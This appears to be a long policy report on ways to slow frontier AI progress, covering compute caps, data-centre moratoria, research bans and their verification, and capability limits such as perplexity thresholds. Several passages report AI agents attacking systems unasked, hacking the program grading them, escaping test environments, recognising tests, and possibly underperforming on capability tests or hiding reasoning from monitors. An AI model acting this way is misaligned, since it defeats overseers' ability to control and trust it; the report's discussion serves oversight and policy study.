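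The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of computing would. If a company had been using half of its computing for research and training, as in Gan's model, the rule would cut that to the equivalent of 10 per cent. This fivefold cut would eventually put effective compute about a year behind where it would otherwise have been, and the delay would then stop growing, as after any one-off cut. If the company's stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, its research computing would return to its old level after 16 months. A longer slowdown would require raising the minimums over time, and the AI Futures Project suggests adjusting them according to the measured capability of companies' models.

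Companies could try to use computing meant for customers to advance their own research. For example, an outside firm could pay to run a company's model, use it to produce training data and sell the data back to the company. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check that the computing a company reported as customer use was really used by customers.

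The safety minimum is harder to enforce, because much research improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results instead of asking a regulator to separate the two. A company that used its safety computing for capability research would then be paying for work that also helped its competitors. But it might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent, allow some exceptions to publication, and raise the minimum if the arrangement worked.

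Its preferred long-term policy is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate the chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum, for example one per cent a month. A company could then move faster by using safer methods. But a monthly ceiling doesn't limit the total risk. Three companies at one per cent each would reach a combined risk of about 40 per cent after 17 months and 67 per cent after three years. Risk estimates would also be harder to check than shares of computing. Companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked.

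### Caps and taxes on research computing

A government could also limit the amount of research computing instead of its share. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes an annual cap for each company, with a tax that rises as the company approaches it. A separate ceiling on single training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one model. The cap is for dangers that might appear suddenly, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually with capability. As AI became more valuable, companies would be willing to pay more tax, so the tax would deter them less unless the government raised it.

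If a cap froze experimental compute while research staff kept tripling every year, efficiency after three years would be 7 times its starting level instead of 27, a delay of about 15 months. If extra staff could not make up for missing experiments at all, efficiency would reach only 4.3 times its starting level. Halving experimental compute once, and then letting it grow as before, would delay progress by only about five months.

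AI companies already track their computing closely, and a regulator could check their figures for research by subtracting customer use from the total. But a dishonest company could label research as customer use, or split itself into several firms, each with its own cap. Some uses, such as generating synthetic data, are hard to classify. felipecalerof would count as research any computing under a company's control whose outputs help its research, including failed experiments.

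Small companies and universities would stay below the tax threshold. Large companies' safety research would count towards the cap, but felipecalerof would raise the cap for companies that could show they were managing the risks of faster progress. The caps would slow only the leaders, so their followers would catch up.

### Limits on new data centres

A limit on data centres affects every use of computing. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop anyone in the United States from building or upgrading a site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover sites above 20 megawatts that use liquid cooling or supply very high power to each rack of servers.

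Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws to protect workers, electricity customers and the environment, and to require federal approval of AI products before release. The Energy Department could inspect sites and demand records. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Bernie Sanders's Senate office called the bill a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

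If training and experimental compute stopped growing and only research staff kept increasing, effective compute would take three years to grow as much as it normally does in nine months. This is an upper estimate of the bill's effect, because companies could build abroad or move chips from customers to research, the opposite of what a customer minimum does. The bill doesn't define upgrading, so it is unclear whether companies could replace old chips with faster ones.

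The bill would affect useful services as much as research. felipecalerof objects that it would slow the spread of less powerful AI and hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Los Angeles Times that a moratorium would slow critical services and eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs (*Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Most lawmakers of both parties rejected the idea at the time. The Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that a group of current and incoming House members renewed the call after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

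Continuations' blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a milder version, a US–Chinese limit on how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. Inspectors would visit declared sites, look for others by satellite, and track chips through the few companies that make them. Other countries could build more, to serve their own populations.

A limit on electrical power allows more computing as chips do more work per watt. It also covers data centres that aren't used to train AI, which is one reason MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify an AI agreement recommends tracking chips instead.

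### Limits on AI labour

The AI Futures Project's remaining option is an age limit on the AI systems that do research. A company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could use the newest models, so the public would probably see what a model could do before it helped build its successors. Auditors would have to decide which of a model's activities counted as AI research.

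The rule's effect depends on how much AI contributes to research. If AI accounts for a quarter of the growth in research effort, the rule would eventually delay efficiency gains by three months. The delay would be nine months if AI accounts for half and 27 months if it accounts for three quarters. The AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt AI will greatly speed up research therefore have less reason to oppose the rule.

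The TasteVal results suggest that nine months can matter a great deal. Based on the trend since December 2025, a model nine months older than Claude Opus 5.5 would have a multiplier of about 0.3, so companies would do better to let their human experts choose the experiments. The rule would also keep safety researchers from using the newest models, unless the government made an exception for them, which companies might exploit.

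IFP, a think tank, instead proposes that if automated research passes a threshold for severe risk, the government should encourage companies to move computing power and staff into serving customers, building applications or making automated research safer.

### Which research the draft agreement would restrict

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that moves AI towards superintelligence or makes their agreement harder to verify. They list four kinds:

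- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train
- methods for training a model outside monitored facilities, or for evading the limits on training compute
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A research division of the technical body, with a representative from each member country, would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. The division would answer their questions about the boundary and revise it as methods changed, subject to the executive council's veto. Governments would have to penalise banned research and could not fund, teach or publish it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

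The research division would clearly restrict a training method that halved the compute needed for any language model, because developers could use it to train a stronger model within the same limits. A method that saved 2 per cent is harder to judge, since the draft does not define "significantly" or "dramatically". Many small savings add up, so the division might restrict it too. Nobody could use either method in a run above 10^22 operations until the technical body had added it to the approved list.

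A model that finds tumours in medical scans would be legal. Its developers would need no approval below 10^22 operations and could ask for an exemption for a very large run. But a company that adapted a general chatbot to give medical advice would be training an existing model, so it would need an exemption to use 10^23 operations or more. If the tumour researchers invented a training method that also improved chatbots, the division could restrict the method while leaving their model legal.

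Interpretability research, which studies how a trained model produces its answers, fits none of the four restricted kinds of research if it only explains existing models. However, interpretability researchers often train auxiliary models to analyse the main one. The draft counts these as training runs, and large ones would need approval. A study might also reveal why one training method works better than another. Governments would set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries of restricted knowledge, so researchers trying to make AI safer might have to keep their findings secret.

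In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that a ban of this kind would reduce frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If effort stayed at 10 per cent, efficiency would rise by 11 per cent in the first year instead of tripling. If λ and β were both 0.5, it would rise by 38 per cent, because the few remaining researchers would duplicate less of each other's work. In that case, a tenfold gain in efficiency would take about 12 years, compared with about two at the present pace. A research ban could therefore make a fixed training ceiling last much longer, but Scher calls the guess about research effort speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

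### Publication and free expression

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their proposed ban on publishing and teaching would extend to universities, and in the United States it would raise constitutional problems. One precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if someone outside government produces it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech. It might have done so after the government tried in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case. AI methods would be harder to keep secret, because thousands of people in private companies and universities already know them.

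Limiting only the publication of research would interfere less than limiting the research itself. Researchers in risky areas would submit their results to a government reviewer before release. This would probably slow the leading companies very little, since they already keep much of their work secret. Smaller developers and academics would lose more, including those who would have used the methods for harmless applications, as happened with secret patents after the Second World War.

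The AI Futures Project has instead recommended making all AI research public as part of an international slowdown. Companies would have less reason to pay for discoveries that their competitors could use at once, and inspectors would find verification easier. But publication also helps followers catch up, and the AI Futures Project thinks it less desirable for the United States alone to publish everything. No one has measured whether the weaker incentive would slow AI more than the free exchange of methods would speed it up.

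### Limits on people

Few people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighbouring fields, and track where they work. A researcher's own government could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. Governments could also help researchers find other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists.

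As the earlier calculations showed, a limit on people alone would do little to slow progress while companies kept their chips, and even less if AI already did much of the research. Some of the researchers who left the field could do useful work on medicine or other applications. But monitoring might discourage people from entering neighbouring fields that the agreement is supposed to leave unrestricted.

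### Detecting banned research

Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify a research ban. Five of these would encourage compliance or prevent violations, not detect them.

| Target | Candidate mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Secret projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence searches for unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public warnings from leaders; lie detectors; sting operations |
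| Declared companies and researchers (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip-design software; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; education about the rules; records available on request; tests for unexplained gains in capability; secure workplaces |
| Declared chips (5) | Review of training code for new methods; monitoring of what AI models are asked to do; review of training data; classification of chip activity; allowing only approved models |
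| Spread of tools and knowledge (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; securing existing methods and data |

Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for detecting secret projects. Rewards for whistleblowers might help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Lie detectors are unreliable, though even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Short-notice inspections would also be useful. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to demand them, but none has ever done so.

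For declared companies, Scher prefers code review by an AI, which could flag banned methods without showing the code to foreign inspectors. The inspectors would still need proof that the review covered all the code and that nobody had tricked the AI. Signed statements would not stop a competent cheat, and registering research plans would mainly prevent accidental violations, because it is hard to predict what a project will lead to. Tests of finished models could show an unexpected rise in capability but not its cause, and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

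Small experiments are the hardest to detect. About half of the innovations Barnett studied needed less computing speed than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. The draft agreement would let people own clusters twice as large without declaring them. Scher argues that inspectors could still limit the effect of secret experiments, because researchers need large clusters to find out which ideas still work at scale. By reviewing all training code on those clusters, inspectors could stop a secret group from using its discoveries there, but not in a hidden data centre.

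Scher is also doubtful about restrictions on the models themselves. Allowing chips to run only approved models would resemble the software locks on films and music, which have a poor record. Limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data, to make the model worse at AI research, would probably make it worse at ordinary programming too.

Governments could misuse many of these powers for surveillance, political repression or suppressing legitimate research. Scher considers whistleblower programmes one of the safer options in this respect.

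### Inspecting computing jobs

Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety say in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that human inspectors could do much of this work now. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of every computing job. To find automated AI research, they would start with the jobs that used the most computing and check whether those jobs were meant to improve AI capabilities. They could also question the staff responsible and use AI to search the records for other suspicious work.

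Inspectors could also monitor how much computing a company uses to run its models internally, limit how long AI agents work without supervision, and prevent the agents from starting training runs. Governments could limit post-training to approved fields, such as medicine and safety, and inspectors would check the training data. Companies would have to reveal trade secrets to a rival country, but Choussat and Khoja reply that spies and departing employees already take many of these secrets.

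Starting with the largest jobs makes inspection manageable, but a company could split a banned project into many small ones, so inspectors would have to add up the computing used by each team as well as by each job.

Inspectors could measure electricity use to help check a company's records. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected at least 96 per cent of training runs in simulations where the operator did not try to hide them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used the power consumption of a single chip to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. A whole site's power use is less informative, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate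 simulation.

Even a perfect measurement of this kind would not show whether a training run was for a medical model or a more capable chatbot. Nor would it reveal automated research, because an AI system that plans experiments uses chips in much the same way as one that answers customers. Inspectors would have to examine the model's inputs and outputs, and users or the model itself might disguise the work. Running a model also takes relatively few chips, so Scher thinks this monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all relevant clusters. A secret project that used AI for all its research would need no human researchers, so fewer people might report it.

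## Proposals to pace development by capability

A government could regulate the models that companies produce, rather than decide which computing jobs and research topics to permit. Companies could then use as many chips and researchers as they liked, but could not build a more capable model until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate for it. They would do this by submitting a documented argument called a *safety case*.

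Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 170 points on a capability index and will raise it to 180 once companies can reliably catch a model that disobeys its instructions. A company that found a better training method could use it to reach 170 points more cheaply, but not to exceed the limit. The pace of AI progress would depend on research into safeguards, and extra capability research would not speed it up while the limit held.

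### The proposals of 2026

In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. A credible pause would need several well-funded companies in more than one country to agree on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark thought a pause by one company would achieve much less, because it would only change which company led.

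That month Anthropic also asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay the deployment of dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Anthropic listed four risks, including AI that speeds up AI development.

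The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, point out that the request depends on three claims: companies are close to automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and being able to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger.

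By September, Amodei wanted companies to start slowing down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident in which a group of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for safety research.

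Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed the call but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

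On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a US law:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
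- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company that trained a significantly more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait.
- The government could block models above certain levels of capability if safety and security had not improved to match.

The last principle is pacing by capability. The waiting period limits an input, AI labour, as does the nine-month age limit that the AI Futures Project suggested.

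Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. The main test for the first limit would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

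Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They relied on shared standards among companies, whereas Amodei wanted a law. Companies may need government help even to agree on standards. Amodei had noted in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors.

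### What companies say they have slowed

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, according to Altman and Brockman. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says the pause lasted a few weeks and followed the discovery that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half of the tests as tests, but OpenAI still released it. The company's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

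Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour follows what its developers intend. Smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also testing a 14-day waiting period, during which staff may use a new frontier model for safety and security research but not to make later models more capable.

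These steps differ greatly in how much they slow progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of the waiting periods with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
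| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Postponing one training run by six weeks, by contrast, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. Researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, so the postponed run produces a better model than it would have in November. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model and slows the research itself. In the earlier calculation for an age limit, the delay also exceeds the wait once AI accounts for more than half of the growth in research effort. The forecasts are very uncertain, and the one for 60 to 90 days assumes that companies apply the wait to every small improvement.

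Outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word for these pauses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

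Holding a finished model back from the public does not necessarily slow research. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. But Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview in March, when they reported the fourfold gain in productivity mentioned earlier.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Limiting capability requires a way to measure it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed using *perplexity*. This measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text excluded from its training data.

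Suppose a model predicting a three-token text gave the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying the inverses gives 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. The model's perplexity is 4, meaning its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, that is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the better one.

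On OpenAI's main test, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

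Perplexity falls when developers find better methods as well as when they add chips. A perplexity limit would therefore avoid the main weakness of a fixed ceiling on training compute, which is that capability can still rise as efficiency improves. A METR employee makes a similar point in a comment that the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Developers can also calculate perplexity during a training run, so they could stop before crossing the limit.

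The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell unusually fast in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. METR, by contrast, concluded that AI accounted for most of the speed-up at Anthropic. Both accounts may be right, because perplexity covers only the initial training, while METR looked at overall capability.

Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses. Developers use different test texts, so their figures are hard to compare, and perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Its minimum is also unknown, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A small improvement near that minimum may mean a large gain in ability. OpenAI uses its own internal code as the test text, so outsiders can't reproduce its figures.

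The most serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements from later training or from letting a model reason before it answers. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart, but Zvi notes that their perplexities differ little.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with figures for Claude and a comparison of OpenAI's models. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these numbers, in which the scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

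| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. It would also have missed the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. If Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch AI's, that gain is equivalent to a roughly 30-fold increase in training compute. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 show the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with almost no difference in perplexity.

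Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the measure. Under a limit, they would want their models to appear worse at prediction. They could, for example, leave out training data that resembles the test text.

A limit on initial training alone would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. If the practice problems used in reinforcement learning have flaws, a model can learn to get a high score without doing the task, so the limit might make models less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with larger initial training misbehave slightly less, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes those results harder to interpret.

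These objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, but OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Pachocki's case also depends on the view that dangerous surprises come from initial training, which creates new abilities that nobody can predict, and that later training mostly brings these abilities out. Kaplan accepts part of the concern because models with stronger initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors cannot read it.

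### What a better yardstick would need

A better measure would cover the finished system, including its reasoning and tools. Kaplan suggests combining capability indexes with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Companies would also track how much AI speeds up their research, have auditors work on site, and wait before using a new model to build its successor.

The tests would have to be hard enough to show what a model cannot do, so benchmarks that models have nearly mastered would be of little use. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests using unsolved problems. Solving one would be good evidence of a model's ability, but failing would give little indication of how close the model came.

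Companies usually tune their models to score well on capability tests, but a capability limit would reward them for scoring badly. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect deliberate underperformance by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. Auditors would need access to unreleased models, and some of the test questions would have to stay private.

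The rule would also need a way to measure safeguards. In a June review of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found no agreed way to evaluate loss of control or AI that improves itself. The framework would have a government centre develop the methods later, with the companies it would be measuring.

Anthropic proposed three measurements in September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The first is the share of its AI research that Claude leads, which was 26 per cent, though Claude contributed in some way to more than 90 per cent. The second is how well automated monitors supervise its AI agents. The third is the share of research computing that goes to safety, which was 6 per cent in one week of July. These figures could show that automation is growing faster than oversight, but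 more computing for safety research does not prove that a model is safe.

### What existing law reaches

The main American and European AI laws mostly govern what companies release, what they disclose and how they manage risk. They do not limit how fast companies may do research.

In June 2026 the US government took two measures concerning access to finished AI models. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Amodei wanted mandatory tests, including tests for automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 12 June the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials objected to a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Zvi's *AI #173*. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many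 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the arrangement as a licensing system in practice.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, both laws put duties only on developers, not on the companies that supply their computing power.

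These laws can also fail to cover capable models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi also worries that companies will treat required risk reports as a formality, since Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own.

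Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

The scope of that exemption is in dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, and the Commission has reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, a company might also be free to use an unreleased model to build its successor. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations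 as early as December, which may test the lawyers' argument.

Longer safety checks before release would not close this gap. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, US regulation seems to be moving towards such checks, but they do not slow the growth of capability. Amodei's principles would also cover training and internal use.

### Capability limits compared with limits on inputs

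A limit on capability allows more innovation below the limit than a cap on research computing does. Companies could make existing abilities cheaper, build specialised systems and try unusual designs without using up a computing allowance. They could also choose safer methods that need more computing, which a cap would discourage. Above the limit, however, the rule would block everything a better general model could do. A biologist hoping for a better research assistant would have to wait, even if the danger came from the model's hacking ability. Separate limits for separate dangers would block fewer harmless uses but would need more tests.

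Limits on research inputs start to slow progress earlier than limits on capability do. The AI Futures Project expects that a constant cap on the share of computing used for research would cause most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak. The group would prefer the delay to come later, when the risks are higher and AI can help with safety research. A capability limit doesn't slow progress until models approach the dangerous level, so it could concentrate the delay there.

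The rule might also take effect too late. A training run can produce a more capable model than anyone expected, and by then the company has a model it could misuse or someone could steal. Assessment also takes time. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about two thirds during a three-month review unless the company stops development.

Limits on computing are easier to check than limits on capability. Auditors can count chips and hours, though they still have to decide which hours went to research. To enforce a capability limit, they have to judge what a model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models but sees no way to avoid contested decisions. He prefers caps on research computing.

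A government could use capability tests to decide how tightly to cap computing. A mistaken test result would then make progress somewhat too fast or too slow, instead of leading the government to wrongly allow or ban a model.

### Whether the leading companies would gain

Some critics think these proposals would protect the companies that make them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that frontier companies can afford lawyers to shape the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Le Pogam also objects that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who could shut a model down.

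The size thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal partly address this charge, because a start-up would face no new duties until it had both a very large model and a very large budget or revenue. A mid-sized company close to those thresholds would still have to pay for tests and auditors from a smaller income than Anthropic's. The leading companies could also influence which tests the regulator uses. For instance, a limit on perplexity would favour companies that are good at reinforcement learning.

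A limit on capability restricts the leading developers first. Their competitors could keep improving until they reached the limit, so the leaders would lose some of their advantage. A waiting period has a similar effect if competitors are still using weaker models.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, opposes slowing AI's self-improvement. But he argues that a company that believes in slowing down should stop using its own top-ranked model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Amodei's waiting period would stop the company from using the model for that research for 60 to 90 days, but would not give competitors access to it.

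In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues reject any rule that puts more cautious companies at a disadvantage or is likely to concentrate power in a few hands. A voluntary agreement could easily put cautious companies at a disadvantage, because a company that refused to sign could overtake those that kept to the limit. A law that covered every large developer would avoid that problem, but would give more power to the regulator that sets the limit.

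## Whether the time gained would be kept, and what it would cost

A slowdown helps only if the delay lasts and people make good use of it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that many people who feared human extinction from AI had given little thought to slowing it down before dismissing the idea. Grace had no strong view on whether any particular attempt would help, and listed the usual objections. A slowdown might let less careful rivals take the lead, postpone the danger by only a few years, make later progress more abrupt, or come too early for useful safety research. It might also delay an AI that could protect people from other catastrophes.

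Grace suspected that people often treat a limited effect as no effect, and so think a temporary pause would gain nothing. The economic model described earlier gives rough estimates of some of these effects.

### Computing that piles up during a limit

An *overhang* is computing or ideas that pile up during a slowdown and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose a limit lasts two years and then ends all at once. If the stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the rate given earlier for the world's supply, companies would have 10.9 times as many chips when the limit ends as when it began.

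The table gives effective compute, starting from 1. Without a limit, training compute grows as fast as the chip stock, and research effort and efficiency both triple every year, with λ and β equal to 1. A limit on training holds the largest training run at its starting size. A limit on research stops all research, and research effort returns to its old path as soon as the limit ends.

| Two-year limit on | Just before it ends | Just after it ends | One year later |
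|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 | 98 | 970 |
| Training only | 9 | 98 | 970 |
| Research only | 11 | 11 | 680 |
| Training and research | 1 | 11 | 680 |

If the limit covers only training, effective compute jumps 11-fold on the day it ends, and AI is then exactly where it would have been without the limit. At 4.5 points per doubling, the jump is about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

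If the limit covers only research, companies keep using their new chips to train larger models with the old methods, so AI doesn't jump ahead on the day the limit ends. But in the following year efficiency rises 19-fold instead of threefold, because research effort is nine times its original level and new ideas are no harder to find than before the limit. Limiting both training and research stops progress for two years, but a year after the limit ends, AI is less than two months behind where it would have been without the limit. With λ and β at 0.5, it is about five months behind.

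These figures are close to the worst case, because they assume companies can use all their new chips and researchers at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* places the truth somewhere between this kind of catch-up and a model in which progress resumes at its old rate, so that a two-year pause causes a permanent two-year delay. Developers learn from each training run how to manage a larger one, so a company that skipped several sizes would probably waste some of its computing power. A company with weaker models would also have earned less revenue, attracted less investment and had less help from AI in its research.

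A full catch-up has little historical precedent. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for outside interruptions followed by unusually fast growth. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress on the record in 1939, while engines kept improving. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and two years of very rapid gains followed, but they did not quite reach the pre-war trend.

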